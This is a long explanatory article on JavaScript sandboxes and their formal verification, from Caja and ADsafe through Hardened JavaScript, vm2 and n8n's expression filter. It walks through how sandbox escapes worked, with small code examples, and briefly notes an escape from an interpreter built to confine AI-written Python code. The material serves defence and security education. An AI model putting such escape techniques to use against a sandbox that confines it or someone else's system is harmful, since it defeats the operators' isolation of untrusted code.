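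Other projects kept using copies of Caja. Jupyter Notebook used an old one to sanitize the output stored in notebooks, so that a reader could open a stranger's file without running anything in it. In August 2021, NVD's *CVE-2021-32798 Detail* recorded that a publicly known Caja bypass could defeat this protection. A script hidden in the notebook ran as soon as the victim opened the file, and because Jupyter is designed to run code for its user, the script could use Jupyter to run any program on the victim's computer. OSV's *GHSA hwvq 6gjx j797* (2021) credits Guillaume Jeanne, who worked at Google, with reporting the flaw. Jupyter fixed it in versions 5.7.11 and 6.4.1, six months after Google stopped issuing patches for Caja.

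## What did formal proof establish?

Each repair to ADsafe, FBJS and Caja closed a route out of the sandbox that somebody had already found. Showing that no routes remain requires a proof that covers every program the checker could accept, because testing can only try some of them. From 2008, several overlapping teams attempted such proofs. Some worked on small languages modeled on FBJS and Caja, others on the functions that a sandbox provides to untrusted code, and one on ADsafe's source code.

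### A mathematical model of JavaScript

A proof about programs needs an exact account of what programs do, but the JavaScript standard is written in English. *An operational semantics for JavaScript*, by Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly, turned the 1999 edition into formal rules, with the help of experiments on several browsers. Each rule describes one small step, from the current contents of memory, scope and part of the program still to run to the next state of all three. One of the simplest rules removes the brackets around a finished value, so `(5)` becomes `5`. The rules fill about 60 pages, and proofs about them had to be done by hand, which Maffeis and Taly called "taxing".

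Researchers who tried to prove that FBJS and ADsafe isolated guest code found flaws instead, so they looked for subsets of JavaScript that they could prove something about.

They proved that a program in their first subset can use only properties that appear by name in its text or belong to a fixed list that the engine uses by itself, such as `toString` and the numbers that index arrays. To keep a guest program from using a property outside that list, a host only has to search the program's text for the property's name. The host must also search any of its own functions that the guest can call, because the theorem assumes that memory contains no host code at the start. The subset excludes `eval`, loops over property names and computed lookups, so a programmer has to write `a.slice(n, n + 1).pop()` instead of `a[n]` to get item `n` of an array.

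Later in 2009, Maffeis and colleagues restored computed lookups and `this` by adding rewriting and wrappers. They considered the result comparable to FBJS from a developer's point of view. They proved that a rewritten guest never uses a property on the host's denylist, and that two guests with different prefixes share no global variables except a fixed set of built-in names. The host has to run its setup code before any guest starts.

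The second guarantee was limited, because guests can share objects as well as variables. In 2010, Maffeis and colleagues reported that two Facebook applications could exchange messages by attaching a property to a built-in function that both inherited. A hostile application could also take over the page by replacing part of a built-in function that Facebook's own code relied on. FBJS's restrictions did not cover what a guest could change through inheritance. The researchers suggested that Facebook's libraries avoid the vulnerable pattern of calls, and Facebook was working on a repair when they published. The researchers made the built-in objects read-only in their next subset.

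That subset came with a more general theory based on the *authority* of a piece of code, which is an upper limit on the properties it can read or write, given what is in memory. Suppose guest A runs before guest B. In an *authority-safe* language, B's authority stays the same if A writes to nothing that B may read. If A writes to something B may read, B can gain at most A's authority, plus access to objects created in the meantime. Maffeis and colleagues proved that in such a language a host only has to check the guests' authority before any of them runs. If no guest may write to anything that a later guest may read, and none may touch what the host forbids, the guests stay isolated until they finish. The theorem assumes that each guest finishes before the next one starts, whereas guests on a real page switch back and forth as the reader clicks.

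The researchers proved that the new subset and the core of Cajita, the smaller of Caja's two dialects, are authority-safe. They also proved that the Cajita core follows a formal version of the object-capability rules. Google had not published a formal specification, so they worked out Cajita's design from the code and simplified it. Their Cajita result applies to that simplified design and assumes that the functions through which a guest reads and writes properties work correctly. They did not verify Caja's code or its translation of the larger dialect, Valija.

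### Every call a guest could make

A theorem about the guest's language does not cover mistakes in the host's functions. Besides the coercion flaw in `dom.tag`, Maffeis and colleagues found two such mistakes in ADsafe's library. A method called `ephemeral` returned `this` without checking it, so a guest that called it without an object received the global object. Another function returned an object that gave direct access to the page's elements, which ADsafe was supposed to provide only inside wrappers. Crockford promptly fixed both.

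Taly, Erlingsson and colleagues, in *Automated Analysis of Security-Critical JavaScript APIs*, built a tool to search for mistakes of this kind. They illustrate the difficulty with a log that guests may write to but never read. In slightly simplified form, the host's code is:

```js
const log = [];
const api = {
  push: function (x) { log.push(x); },
  store: function (i, x) { log[i] = x; }
};
```

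Neither function returns the array, but `store` doesn't check that `i` is a number, so a guest can use it to replace the array's `push` method. The next time the guest calls `api.push`, the host calls the guest's replacement, with the array as `this`. Someone reviewing the functions one at a time would probably miss the leak, because each looks harmless on its own and the attack requires calling both.

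The tool, ENCAP, ignores the order of calls because the possible sequences are endless. It first turns the host's code into a list of facts about which variables and properties may refer to which objects. It then adds a guest that makes every call it can with every object it can get, and applies a set of rules until no new facts appear. Taly and colleagues proved that if the guest holds no forbidden object in the final list, no sequence of calls can leak one. However, ENCAP may report leaks that could never happen. It gave many false alarms on Cajita's library because almost every result there passes through one function, `freeze`, and ENCAP could not track the results separately.

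ENCAP analyzed ADsafe's library in about five and a half minutes and found a flaw that several years of scrutiny had missed. The function `ADSAFE.lib` lets guests store their own libraries under names they choose. It did not check those names, so a guest could use one that ADsafe reserved for hidden page elements to obtain the whole document. The researchers confirmed this in Firefox, Chrome and Safari with a program that JSLint accepted. They proposed checking the name, and Yahoo adopted the repair immediately. ENCAP found no leaks in the repaired library, which amounts to a proof that guests cannot obtain page elements from it.

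That proof holds for a language called SES-light, a version of the 2009 standard's strict mode in which guests cannot alter the built-in objects. No browser ran SES-light, so the researchers wrote a script to make an ordinary browser behave like it, but they had not proved the script correct.

A proof for one version of JavaScript may not carry over to another, even a stricter one. Taly and colleagues give the example of a function that deletes a secret if `this` is an object, then tries to return the secret. If a guest calls it as a plain function in ordinary JavaScript, `this` is the global object, so the function deletes the secret first. In SES-light, `this` is `undefined`, so the function skips the deletion and returns the secret to the guest.

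### A type for everything a guest may hold

Politz and colleagues published the first version of their work in 2011, the same year as ENCAP. They used a type checker to check ADsafe's library for JavaScript as browsers of the time ran it. A *type* describes the values that an expression may produce, such as numbers or strings. A type checker reports a type error wherever a value of the wrong type might appear in a program.

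To be sure that such a checker is right about JavaScript, its makers needed a model of the language small enough for proofs. In *The Essence of JavaScript*, Guha, Saftoiu and Krishnamurthi (2010) defined a core language with fewer than 30 rules and a translation of full JavaScript into it. They tested whether the translation was faithful by running test programs from real browser projects and comparing the results.

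Politz and colleagues then defined a type called *Untrusted* for everything a guest may hold. Numbers, strings and other plain values are Untrusted. An object is Untrusted if every property the guest may name holds an Untrusted value, the guest has not given it a `toString` or `valueOf` method, and its prototype is one of a few safe ones. A function written by the guest is Untrusted because it takes Untrusted arguments and returns an Untrusted result. The definition refers to itself, so a guest that starts with an Untrusted value and follows its properties or calls its functions gets only Untrusted values.

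The global object and the page's elements are not Untrusted. A Bunch, ADsafe's wrapper around page elements, is still Untrusted because it keeps them in `__nodes__`, a property that guests may not name.

Every library function that a guest can call has to work with any Untrusted arguments and return an Untrusted result. In outline, one of them looks like this:

```js
append: function (child) {
  reject_global(this);
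  // add the child to the page
  return this;
}
```

A guest might call `append` on its own, so the checker starts by assuming that `this` could be the global object. The first line stops the function in that case, so the last line can return only Untrusted values. If the first line were missing, the checker would report a type error at `return this`. Politz and colleagues ran the checker on the old version of the library, and it reported the same fault in `ephemeral`. It also reported errors in the faulty versions of `lib` and `dom.tag`.

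The library also uses the browser's functions, so the researchers wrote about 500 lines of type definitions for them. They gave `eval` no type, which makes any use of it an error. `setTimeout`, which calls a function after a delay, can also run a string as code, so its definition allows only functions.

The checker takes about 20 seconds to check the 1,800 lines of ADsafe's library. The researchers had to add 322 annotations, most of them routine, and rewrite some code that was safe but too complicated for the checker. For example, they copied the test in `reject_global` into 48 methods because the checker could not follow it into a separate function. A type error can be a false alarm, so a person has to decide whether the code is unsafe. The checker rejected `dom.tag` even with a test that it had received a plain string. The researchers believed that version was safe, but they had to rewrite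 its table of permitted elements before the checker accepted it.

Eleven lines of the library never passed the checker. Some belong to a substitute for a built-in function that older browsers lacked. The rest are the body of `reject_name`, which determines whether a property name is forbidden, and much of the library relies on its result. A careful reader can check a function that short, but one of the most important parts of the sandbox then depends on a reviewer again.

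Crockford kept changing the library during the study, and at one point added several new Bunch methods. The researchers annotated the new methods and ran the checker again. Proofs done by hand would have required more work after each change.

### ADsafe's four promises

ADsafe had no precise statement of what it guaranteed. Politz and colleagues drafted one from their reading of the code and sent it to Crockford, who amended it. The final version makes four promises, on condition that the host page adds nothing to the built-in prototypes and that every guest passes JSLint:

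| Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A guest cannot load new code or cause ADsafe to load it | Proved |
| A guest cannot get a direct reference to a page element | Proved |
| A guest cannot affect the page outside its own section | Beyond the tools |
| Guests on the same page cannot communicate | False |

Both proofs rest on one theorem. If every part of a guest program is Untrusted and the library passes the type checker, every part is still Untrusted after the program takes a step. The theorem applies again at each later step, so this holds for as long as the program runs. No part of the guest can ever be a page element, because page elements are not Untrusted. The guest also can't load new code, because neither it nor the library can use functions such as `eval`.

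The third promise depends partly on HTML. JSLint checks that the identifier of every element in a guest's section begins with the guest's prefix, but the type checker does not model HTML. The library also has to stop a guest from moving up the page past the top of its section. Politz and colleagues were not sure that their types could express this restriction.

The fourth promise failed after a type error in `getStyle`, a function that reports how an element looks. The function did not check the name of the property it read, so a guest could use it to reach a prototype shared by all the browser's style objects. The guest could then replace the prototype's methods to interfere with the host and other guests. Crockford added a name check. He then pointed out that a guest could still leave data on a shared built-in function for another guest to read, much as in FBJS, and he withdrew the promise.

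### What the proofs took for granted

Many of the popular pages surveyed in 2009 broke the condition about host pages, so the proofs do not apply to them. A host can also give guests its own functions, called interceptors, that have direct access to the page. Politz and colleagues did not check any interceptors, though they note that their tool could.

The researchers also had to trust their model of the browser. They wrote the type definitions by hand, based on what they and others knew about dangerous functions. Their model follows the 1999 standard, but by 2014 browsers had moved to the 2009 edition, which differs in a few corner cases. Browsers have since added methods, such as `flat`, that the model has no types for.

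The verification had a gap even for browsers of the time. In older versions of Firefox, some array methods could return the global object, so ADsafe replaced them with safe versions when it started. The type checker verified the replacements but not that ADsafe installed them. Politz and colleagues considered the risk minor, since anyone can load the library in a browser and check that the replacements are in place.

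A larger gap was that nobody proved the static checker, JSLint, accepts only Untrusted programs, although researchers have since proved some checkers for machine code correct. Politz and colleagues instead tested JSLint by running it and their type checker on ADsafe's sample programs and their own set of bad programs, then comparing the results.

JSLint was supposed to reject property names that begin with an underscore, but it let them through when the programmer put them in quotes. A guest could therefore make an object with its own `__nodes__` property, which the library treated as a real Bunch. The library then passed a real page element to a function the guest had written. ADsafe was designed on the assumption that only its own library could make a Bunch, which was true only if JSLint caught every use of the reserved name. Crockford corrected JSLint. ENCAP's proof also assumes that guests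 cannot use reserved names, so even a perfect library would not have been enough while JSLint had this fault.

Crockford had promised a plate of shrimp to anyone who got a malicious program past JSLint. One of the three researchers was a vegetarian, so Crockford bought the other two all seven shrimp dishes at a restaurant.

The attempts at proof exposed at least eight faults in ADsafe, a small system that people had already examined closely, counting the coercion flaws and the problem with host pages. Most were in the trusted library, so a search for suspicious guest programs would have missed them. The type checker also reduced what a reviewer had to take on trust. For the two promises that Politz and colleagues proved, a reviewer could concentrate on eleven lines of the library, the code that sets it up, the browser definitions, JSLint and the host page.

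## What did later JavaScript sandboxes keep, and have they held?

The proofs about ADsafe apply only to pages that don't modify JavaScript's built-in prototypes, and many popular pages did modify them. A sandbox doesn't have to rely on the publisher to leave the prototypes alone if it freezes them before any untrusted code runs. This is the main idea of Secure ECMAScript (SES), which began as a mode of Caja and which its developers now call Hardened JavaScript.

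Hardened JavaScript keeps object capabilities but drops most of the earlier bans on syntax. Guest code may use `this` and computed lookups such as `lamp[key]`, and no rewriter inserts checks around them. It must run in strict mode, which bans `with` and prevents `this` from defaulting to the global object. SES still searches the source for a few patterns, such as HTML-style comment markers. According to the project's documentation, *SES*, most existing JavaScript libraries can run under these rules.

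Two other sandboxes use different methods. Figma, which makes a browser-based design tool, moved its users' plugins into a separate JavaScript engine. The Node.js package vm2 puts wrappers between the guest's objects and the host's.

### Freezing the built-in objects

In slightly simplified form, a host sets up a guest under Hardened JavaScript like this:

```js
lockdown();
const guest = new Compartment({
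  globals: { print: harden(print) }
});
guest.evaluate(`print("Hello");`);
```

`lockdown` freezes the built-in objects that every program can reach, including the prototypes of arrays, functions and ordinary objects. `Compartment` creates an environment with its own global object. That object holds harmless built-ins such as `JSON`, plus whatever the host adds, which here is a `print` function. It has no `document` for guest code to use. `harden` freezes `print` and everything reachable from it through properties and prototypes, so the guest cannot alter a function that the host also uses.

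All compartments share the same frozen built-ins, so after `lockdown`, a script that tried to give every string a new method, as People magazine's did, would fail. The restriction also applies to the host. Warner (2019), in *Realms and Evaluator Shim Security*, explains that a host must make any changes to built-in objects at startup, before the freeze, with code that it trusts not to do damage. Publishers whose pages depended on libraries like Prototype would probably have refused the restriction, but a company building a new application around the sandbox can plan for it.

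Many escapes from the AngularJS sandbox used an object's `constructor` property, which freezing the object does not hide. SES leaves the property accessible, but makes the `constructor` of the shared function prototype a dummy that only throws errors. Each compartment has its own `Function`, and code created with it can access only that compartment's global object. SES also disables the clock and the random number generator unless the host supplies them. These are the two channels that Caja's designers knowingly left open.

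The freeze protects only what the language provides. Van Cutsem, in *Object-capability security for JavaScript applications*, a set of lecture slides, uses the example of a log that one module, Alice, should only write to and another, Bob, should only read. If both modules get the whole log, Bob can misuse it in four ways. It can write to the log, empty the array of messages that `read` returns, replace the log's `write` method, or replace the `push` method that all arrays inherit and that `write` uses. `lockdown` prevents only the last of these. The host's programmer has to prevent the others:

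```js
function createLog() {
  const entries = [];
  return harden({
    write: function (text) { entries.push(text); },
    read: function () { return entries.slice(); }
  });
}
const log = createLog();
alice(log.write);
bob(log.read);
```

`harden` stops Bob from replacing the methods. JavaScript's `Object.freeze` would not be enough, because it leaves the functions inside an object changeable. `entries.slice()` makes a copy of the array, which Bob can empty without affecting the log. Bob never receives `write`. No sandbox could make these choices by itself, since only the programmer knows what Alice and Bob are supposed to do.

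The project's website, *Hardened JavaScript*, lists three main users. Agoric uses it to confine smart contracts, which are programs that manage digital assets on a blockchain. Moddable uses it to confine programs on small embedded devices. MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, uses it for plugins and for its own software, through a tool called LavaMoat that puts each package in a separate compartment. Van Cutsem quotes a 2018 estimate from npm that the average modern web application has over 1,000 modules and that 97% of its code comes from npm. The guest code is therefore often a library that the developers chose but may never have read.

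### The same flaws, two repairs

In 2019, SES still gave host and guest separate built-ins. It used the Realms shim, a library that imitated a proposed JavaScript feature. The library gave each guest a *realm*, a complete new set of built-in objects such as `Object` and `Array`. A guest could change its own array prototype without affecting the host's. But both sets belonged to the same engine, so a host object also worked in the guest's code. If one leaked to the guest, the guest could follow its `constructor` to the host's unfrozen built-ins and from there to the whole page.

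Figma chose the Realms shim for its plugins that year. Figma's *How to build a plugin system on the web* describes two earlier attempts. The first ran each plugin in an iframe that could only exchange messages with the editor. The editor had to send the plugin a copy of the document before the plugin could do anything, which took 14 seconds for one very large Microsoft file. Plugin authors, many of them designers, also had trouble with the asynchronous code that messages require.

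Figma's second attempt ran plugins in Duktape, a small JavaScript interpreter that it compiled to WebAssembly. WebAssembly is a low-level format that browsers run in its own area of memory, and it can reach the page only through functions that the host supplies. Figma considered this secure "in a way that's easy to reason about", but Duktape was slower than the browser's own engine and didn't work with the browser's debugging tools. The Realms shim offered full speed and ordinary debugging.

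Figma kept the interpreter as a backup. Its engineers had noticed that even a logging function was dangerous if they passed it to a plugin directly, because the function's prototype chain led out of the sandbox. They didn't want every colleague who added a feature for plugins to have to think about this. So they wrote an interface of about 500 lines that passed only numbers, strings and *handles*, which are tokens that stand for an object without giving access to it. They built everything else on top of this interface, which worked with either the shim or an interpreter.

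GitHub user XmiliaH reported the first escape from the shim on 14 September 2019. Warner (2019), in *Realms-shim Security Updates*, describes it and three more reported over the next eight days. The shim had to allow the real `eval` for a single lookup, then switch back to a safe version. Its security depended on that switch always happening, but guest code could prevent it by running out of stack space at the wrong moment. To fix this, Agoric stopped sharing the switch between evaluations and then rewrote it.

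The second escape came from one of the shim's safety checks. When the shim rejected a program that seemed to contain an HTML comment, it threw an error that belonged to the host's realm, so a guest that caught the error had a host object. Agoric already copied some errors into the guest's realm and began copying all of them. The copying function was also flawed, because it used a feature that depends on the array prototype, which the guest could change. In the remaining case, a built-in function gave the guest access to one of the host's functions.

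Figma's response appears in Figma's *An update on plugin security* (2019). The company stopped approving new plugins on the day of the first report, and four days later it blocked updates to existing ones, since an update reached every user at once. Its staff reviewed each new plugin by hand, but only for the quality of the user's experience. They did not rely on reading the code for security because an audit can miss things. (They did audit the published plugins after the incident, and found no evidence that any had exploited the flaws.)

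Agoric patched the shim, but on 25 September, eleven days after the first report, Figma replaced it with QuickJS, another small JavaScript engine compiled to WebAssembly. Figma traced the flaws to the shim mixing up host and guest objects, which was possible because both belonged to the browser's engine. A QuickJS object is stored as bytes in WebAssembly memory, so the browser's engine can't treat it as one of its own. Figma accepted that some plugins would run somewhat slower.

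Agoric instead put host and guest in a single realm, where they shared the same frozen built-ins. A leaked array or error is of little use to the guest, because it leads only to frozen prototypes that the guest can already reach. By late October the list of known bugs had grown to eleven, and Warner judged that eight of them could not have led to an escape under the new design.

One of the other three depended on a bug in Microsoft's Edge browser, and another was the problem with `eval`. The third came from two changes to the shim that were each safe alone. Callers could supply functions that rewrote a program before it ran, and the developers had moved the shim's mandatory checks into the same list as those functions. Later, while repairing other flaws, they began joining the two parts of the list with the array method `concat`, which lets the first array control the result. The guest's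 functions came first, so a guest could leave out the checks. Warner suggested joining the lists with syntax that treats them all alike.

Agoric then stopped maintaining the shim. But Warner expected realms to be easier to secure if browsers built them into their engines, because engines have more information about where an object comes from and mostly aren't written in JavaScript.

### Flaws since the redesign

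In the summer of 2021, engineers from MetaMask and one from Agoric tried to break the redesigned SES, reading the code line by line with its maintainers. According to Agoric's *Purple Teaming* (2021), they found no critical flaw and no way for code to escape a compartment. Both companies depended on the software, so the review was not independent, but they also had good reason to want any flaws found.

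As of July 2026, GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Ses package* listed one flaw each for 2022, 2023 and 2025, and none for 2026. The 2022 flaw was in how `harden` treated unusual property names on typed arrays, which hold raw numbers.

The 2023 flaw was the most serious. SES has to block `import` expressions in guest code because they load more code, and the engine would run them with the host's authority. A guest could evade the block by placing the expression directly after a certain piece of ordinary syntax. OSV's *CVE-2023-39532* (2023) rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 and notes that a guest needed no references from the host to exploit it. The damage depended on the host environment. In Node.js, a guest could run any code. A web page with a well-chosen security policy, which tells the browser where scripts may come from, would probably have been safe. On Moddable's engine, the guest could usually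 load only modules already on the device. The maintainers patched six release lines.

This was a failure to recognize forbidden syntax, the same kind of mistake that broke Caja. Hardened JavaScript needs far fewer syntax rules than its predecessors, but the ones it kept have to be just as reliable.

The 2025 flaw arose from a detail of how JavaScript stores variables:

```js
var city = "Oslo";
const street = "Storgata";
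window.city;              // "Oslo"
window.street;            // undefined
```

Every script on the page can use both names, but only `city` is a property of the global object. When a guest used a name, SES checked whether the host's global object had a property of that name and, if so, hid it. If not, SES treated the variable as nonexistent and passed the lookup on, so that the programmer would get the usual error message. A guest could therefore read `street`. The fix, according to GitHub's *GHSA-H9W6-F932-GQ62* (2025), was to stop passing on any lookup. As a result, a programmer who misspells a variable's name now gets `undefined` instead of an error.

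A student at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology in South Korea found this flaw. GitHub lists every version before 1.12.0 as affected, including whichever one the MetaMask engineers examined in 2021.

### Proxies around everything

Node.js has a module called `vm` that runs code with a global object of its own. Its documentation warns programmers not to use it for untrusted code, because the host's objects are only a few steps up the prototype chain, much as they were with the Realms shim. vm2 tries to make the module safe by placing a *proxy* around every object that passes between host and guest. A proxy is a wrapper that JavaScript itself provides, and it runs a function of the programmer's choice whenever someone uses the object:

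```js
const lamp = { colour: "red" };
const guarded = new Proxy(lamp, {
  get: function (target, name) {
    if (name === "colour") return target.colour;
  }
});
guarded.colour;           // "red"
guarded.constructor;      // undefined
```

Guest code given `guarded` can read the lamp's colour but can't follow `constructor` to the host's built-ins. The proxy doesn't require rewriting the guest's code, as FBJS's `idx` did, because the engine calls the proxy on every access.

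Wrapping is difficult because it has to be complete. If a guest calls a wrapped function, the result needs a proxy too, as does any error the function throws and anything it passes to one of the guest's own functions. Programmers call a full set of such wrappers a *membrane*.

AlHamdan and Staicu (2023), in *Sanddriller*, studied 15 earlier escapes from vm2. In every one, a host object had reached the guest without a proxy, mostly because of a bug in the membrane. For example, vm2 gave guests a few functions from `process`, the object through which a Node.js program interacts with the operating system. A guest that called one of them incorrectly got an error that vm2 had not wrapped in a proxy. The second escape from the Realms shim worked in much the same way.

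Some host objects reached guests without passing through the membrane. AlHamdan and Staicu found that the `vm` module could create an unwrapped error while a guest was running its own functions, with no call to the host for vm2 to intercept. The fault seemed to lie in Node's C++ code for preparing error reports, and it appeared only if the guest's program contained a seemingly superfluous line. When the researchers reported it, the Node.js team answered that the vulnerability was in the sandboxes, since the team had never promised that `vm` was secure, but agreed to make the warning in the documentation clearer. vm2's maintainers had to change their code heavily to work around the fault by restricting guests' access to error reports.

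An `import` expression also produced an unwrapped host object. vm2 fixed this by banning such expressions, which added a syntax rule to a sandbox built on proxies.

In October 2022 vm2 had about 3.5 million downloads a week. Its maintainers had been slow to answer AlHamdan and Staicu's first reports, and at one point offered to hand the project over to them. More escapes followed in 2022 and 2023, several again involving errors. In July 2023 the maintainers shut the project down and advised users to switch to isolated-vm, which runs guest code in a separate instance of the engine.

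vm2 later came back, and so did the escapes. The one from January 2026 involved *promises*, objects that stand for a result that isn't ready yet. vm2 had added its safeguards to its own version of the built-in promise, on the assumption that guests would use that one. But when a program calls an asynchronous function, the engine returns its original kind of promise, which vm2 had left unguarded. The repair extended the safeguards to the original.

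In May 2026 the project published thirteen advisories. Some of the flaws were familiar, such as one that exposed the host's prototypes to the guest. Another depended on a WebAssembly feature new in Node 25. A membrane protects the host only if its developers know every way a program can get an object from the engine, and a new version of the engine can add one. Caja failed for the same reason in 2017.

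### Testing with other people's programs

AlHamdan and Staicu found many of the flaws they reported with SandDriller, a tool that automatically looks for unwrapped host objects. They had noticed that much of the code in earlier escapes looked harmless and used obscure parts of the language. So they started with 46,606 small programs that engine developers use to test their engines, most of them from JavaScript's official test suite.

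SandDriller inserts checks into each program wherever a new object could arrive from outside, such as the result of a function call or a caught error. When the program runs inside a sandbox, each check follows all of the new object's properties, then the properties of those objects, until it finds nothing new. It looks for three signs of an escape: a secret value that the tool hid in the host's global object, a route to the function that loads Node's modules, and a prototype chain that ends in a different object from the sandbox's own. The last sign can be a false alarm, so the tool tries to use the suspicious object to change something in the host and reports an escape only if this works.

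The tool also makes up to five variants of each program by adding a pattern that had appeared in nine of 27 known escapes. The researchers tested six sandboxes, five of them in three versions of Node.js and ADsafe in a browser:

| Sandbox | Test runs that broke the sandbox |
|---|---|
| vm2 | 82 |
| Realms shim | 115 |
| safe-eval | 35,536 |
| near-membrane (Salesforce) | 39,570 |
| ADsafe | 45,287 |
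| SES | 0 |

A few causes account for most of these figures, so they are not counts of separate flaws. The paper's abstract reports eight previously unknown escapes and two crashes. Its introduction reports 13 distinct problems, 12 of them confirmed, and the confirmed ones include flaws in sandboxes outside the six.

ADsafe did worst because it still depended on JSLint to reject dangerous code, and recent versions of JSLint no longer enforce ADsafe's rules. The library that Politz and colleagues had verified was therefore running guest code that nobody had checked. Salesforce's developers said they knew about the problem in the Node.js version of near-membrane and that neither they nor their customers used that version. The Realms shim's maintainers marked it as deprecated more than two years after Agoric had stopped fixing it.

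SES was the only one of the six that SandDriller did not break, and the only one that froze the built-ins. It also had the most errors and timeouts, partly because some of the test programs try to change a prototype. AlHamdan and Staicu suggest that freezing may improve isolation but break some legitimate code.

A clean result from such a tool is encouraging but doesn't prove that a sandbox is secure. The critical flaw in SES became public on 8 August 2023, the day before the conference where the researchers presented their work. SES had also attracted far less attention than vm2. Programmers downloaded vm2 about 200 times as often, according to AlHamdan and Staicu, which gave attackers and researchers more reason to study it. Still, the difference in design probably matters more than the difference in popularity. Guest code can escape vm2 through almost any unwrapped host object, while most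 such objects are useless to guest code in SES.

### How much the guest and host share

The three designs differ most in what a guest and its host have in common:

| Design | Shared between guest and host | What a leaked host object gives the guest |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened JavaScript | Engine and one frozen set of built-ins | The object's own powers, but no route to the host's global object through its prototypes |
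| vm2 | Engine, with two sets of built-ins and proxies between them | Usually control of the host |
| Figma since 2019 | Numbers, strings and handles | Does not arise, as the engines cannot exchange objects |

Figma's design doesn't need to restrict the guest's syntax, and new features in the browser's engine don't become available to the guest. Reviewers still have to check the interface between the two engines and look for bugs in the guest's engine and in WebAssembly itself.

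V8, the engine in Chrome and Node.js, can also run code in separate *isolates*, instances that have their own memory heaps and share no objects. isolated-vm uses this design, and the workflow tool n8n later adopted it. When AlHamdan and Staicu began their study, they found no published advisories for any sandbox of this general kind, including those that use separate processes. They were surprised that developers preferred vm2, and attributed the preference to speed and the inconvenience of copying data. A program that uses a third-party library usually needs to pass objects back and forth.

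AlHamdan and Staicu then found flaws in two of these sandboxes. isolated-vm let a host give its guest a reference to a host function, and the guest could use any such reference to run its own code in the host. The maintainers first replied that their users knew about this, but they fixed the problem after the researchers showed them several programs whose developers evidently had not known. The other sandbox, jailed, ran each guest in its own process but left it Node's powerful built-in functions, so a guest could do much of its damage without escaping the sandbox.

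Separation does help with two problems that Hardened JavaScript does not try to solve. A guest in a compartment can stop the whole program by entering an endless loop, because host and guest share a thread. A guest with a precise clock may also be able to infer secrets held in the same process by timing operations. The SES maintainers therefore told AlHamdan and Staicu that they recommend running untrusted code in its own thread or process as a second barrier. Figma's plugins run on the editor's main thread and can freeze it too. The company accepted this because plugins run only when users start them, so users can tell what caused a freeze.

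## What happened when such filters were put in front of workflow and agent code?

Hardened JavaScript and isolates were both available by 2025, but n8n, a platform companies use to automate tasks across their software, still protected its servers by inspecting and rewriting syntax trees, much as Facebook had in 2008. Between December 2025 and September 2026, n8n and outside researchers disclosed at least nine ways around this filter. Hugging Face, which hosts and distributes AI models, had written a restricted interpreter for AI-written Python code, and researchers escaped from that too.

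### Expressions that run on a server

An n8n workflow is a chain of steps, such as reading a customer's message, having a language model summarize it and posting the summary to a support team. Whoever builds the workflow fills in the details with *expressions*, short pieces of JavaScript in double braces. For example, `{{ $json.email }}` takes the email address from the data passed to the current step.

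AngularJS templates used the same notation, but their expressions ran in a visitor's browser. n8n expressions run on the server, so one that escapes the sandbox can run operating-system commands there. The server is also an attractive target because, as the security firm JFrog told The Hacker News (2026), n8n "holds the keys to core tools, functions, and data" across a whole organization.

The filter rewrites each expression before it runs. Socket's *@n8n/expression-runtime* describes the main steps, which in simplified form turn the code on the left into the code in the comments:

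```js
$json.email;              // this.$json.email
$json["e" + "mail"];      // this.$json[this.__sanitize("e" + "mail")]
```

Here `this` is an object that holds the workflow's data. The rewriter turns every name the expression uses but does not define into a property of that object, so a reference to Node's `process` object should yield nothing. `__sanitize` checks computed property names at run time and blocks dangerous ones, such as `constructor` and `__proto__`. n8n checks names written directly in the expression by inspecting the syntax tree.

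This is close to the design of FBJS, with `this.` in place of Facebook's prefix and `__sanitize` in place of `idx`. As in FBJS, guest and host ran in the same engine and shared its built-in objects.

An attacker needed an account with permission to edit workflows, but could then give a workflow a public web address, which let anyone on the internet trigger the hostile expression. n8n's *Security Advisory* told administrators who could not update at once to let only fully trusted users edit workflows, although the sandbox was mainly needed for users who were not fully trusted. The advisory added that this restriction would not remove the risk completely.

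### Nine flaws in nine months

Most of the flaws have a close precedent among the web sandboxes. They appear here under their CVE numbers, the public identifiers for security flaws, with the date of the advisory, the public record or the repair:

| Date | Flaw | What n8n assumed | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2025 | CVE-2025-68613 | Inside a function, `this` is still the workflow's data | FBJS methods that returned `window` |
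| 27 January 2026 | CVE-2026-1470 | Deprecated syntax needs no rule | `with`, which ADsafe and FBJS banned |
| February 2026 | CVE-2026-25049 | Property names are strings | FBJS's `idx` |
| 25 February 2026 | CVE-2026-27577 | The rewriter catches every use of `process` | Caja's search for variable names |
| 22 July 2026 | CVE-2026-65591 | Not published | Unclear |
| 22 July 2026 | CVE-2026-72765 | The rules for one kind of function cover all kinds | Asynchronous functions in Caja |
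| 3 September 2026 | CVE-2026-85165 | Names occur only where the rewriter looks for them | Caja's search for variable names |
| 8 September 2026 | CVE-2026-86083 | Shared built-in functions stay intact | AngularJS's `charAt` |
| 8 September 2026 | CVE-2026-86076 | A guest cannot replace the check | FBJS's `ref` |

The first flaw broke a basic assumption of n8n's filter, that `this` would lead to harmless data. Geordie AI, a security company, traced the flaw to functions defined inside an expression. Inside such a function, `this` could be Node's global object, just as it was when the heater's `power` function ran on its own. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-68613* (2025), the flaw had been present since version 0.211.0, and n8n fixed it in versions 1.120.4, 1.121.1 and 1.122.0.

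Attackers have used this flaw. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added it to its catalogue of exploited flaws on 11 March 2026 and set a deadline of 25 March for applying the fix, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-68613*. Most of the evidence against the web sandboxes came from researchers' demonstrations, so this is a useful sign that such flaws also matter in practice.

JFrog found the January flaw. SecurityWeek's *N8n Vulnerabilities Could Lead to Remote Code Execution* reports that n8n's parser still accepted a deprecated statement that the filter did not handle properly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical and High Severity n8n Sandbox Flaws Allow RCE* identifies the statement as `with`. It let an expression reach the `Function` constructor indirectly and run unrestricted code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-1470* (2026) rates the flaw 9.9 out of 10 and lists fixes in three release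 lines.

This mistake was avoidable, because JSLint and Facebook's preprocessor had both rejected `with` about seventeen years earlier. Strict mode bans `with` and stops `this` from defaulting to the global object, so running expressions in strict mode would probably have stopped both the December and the January attacks, even without the filter.

### A string that was not a string

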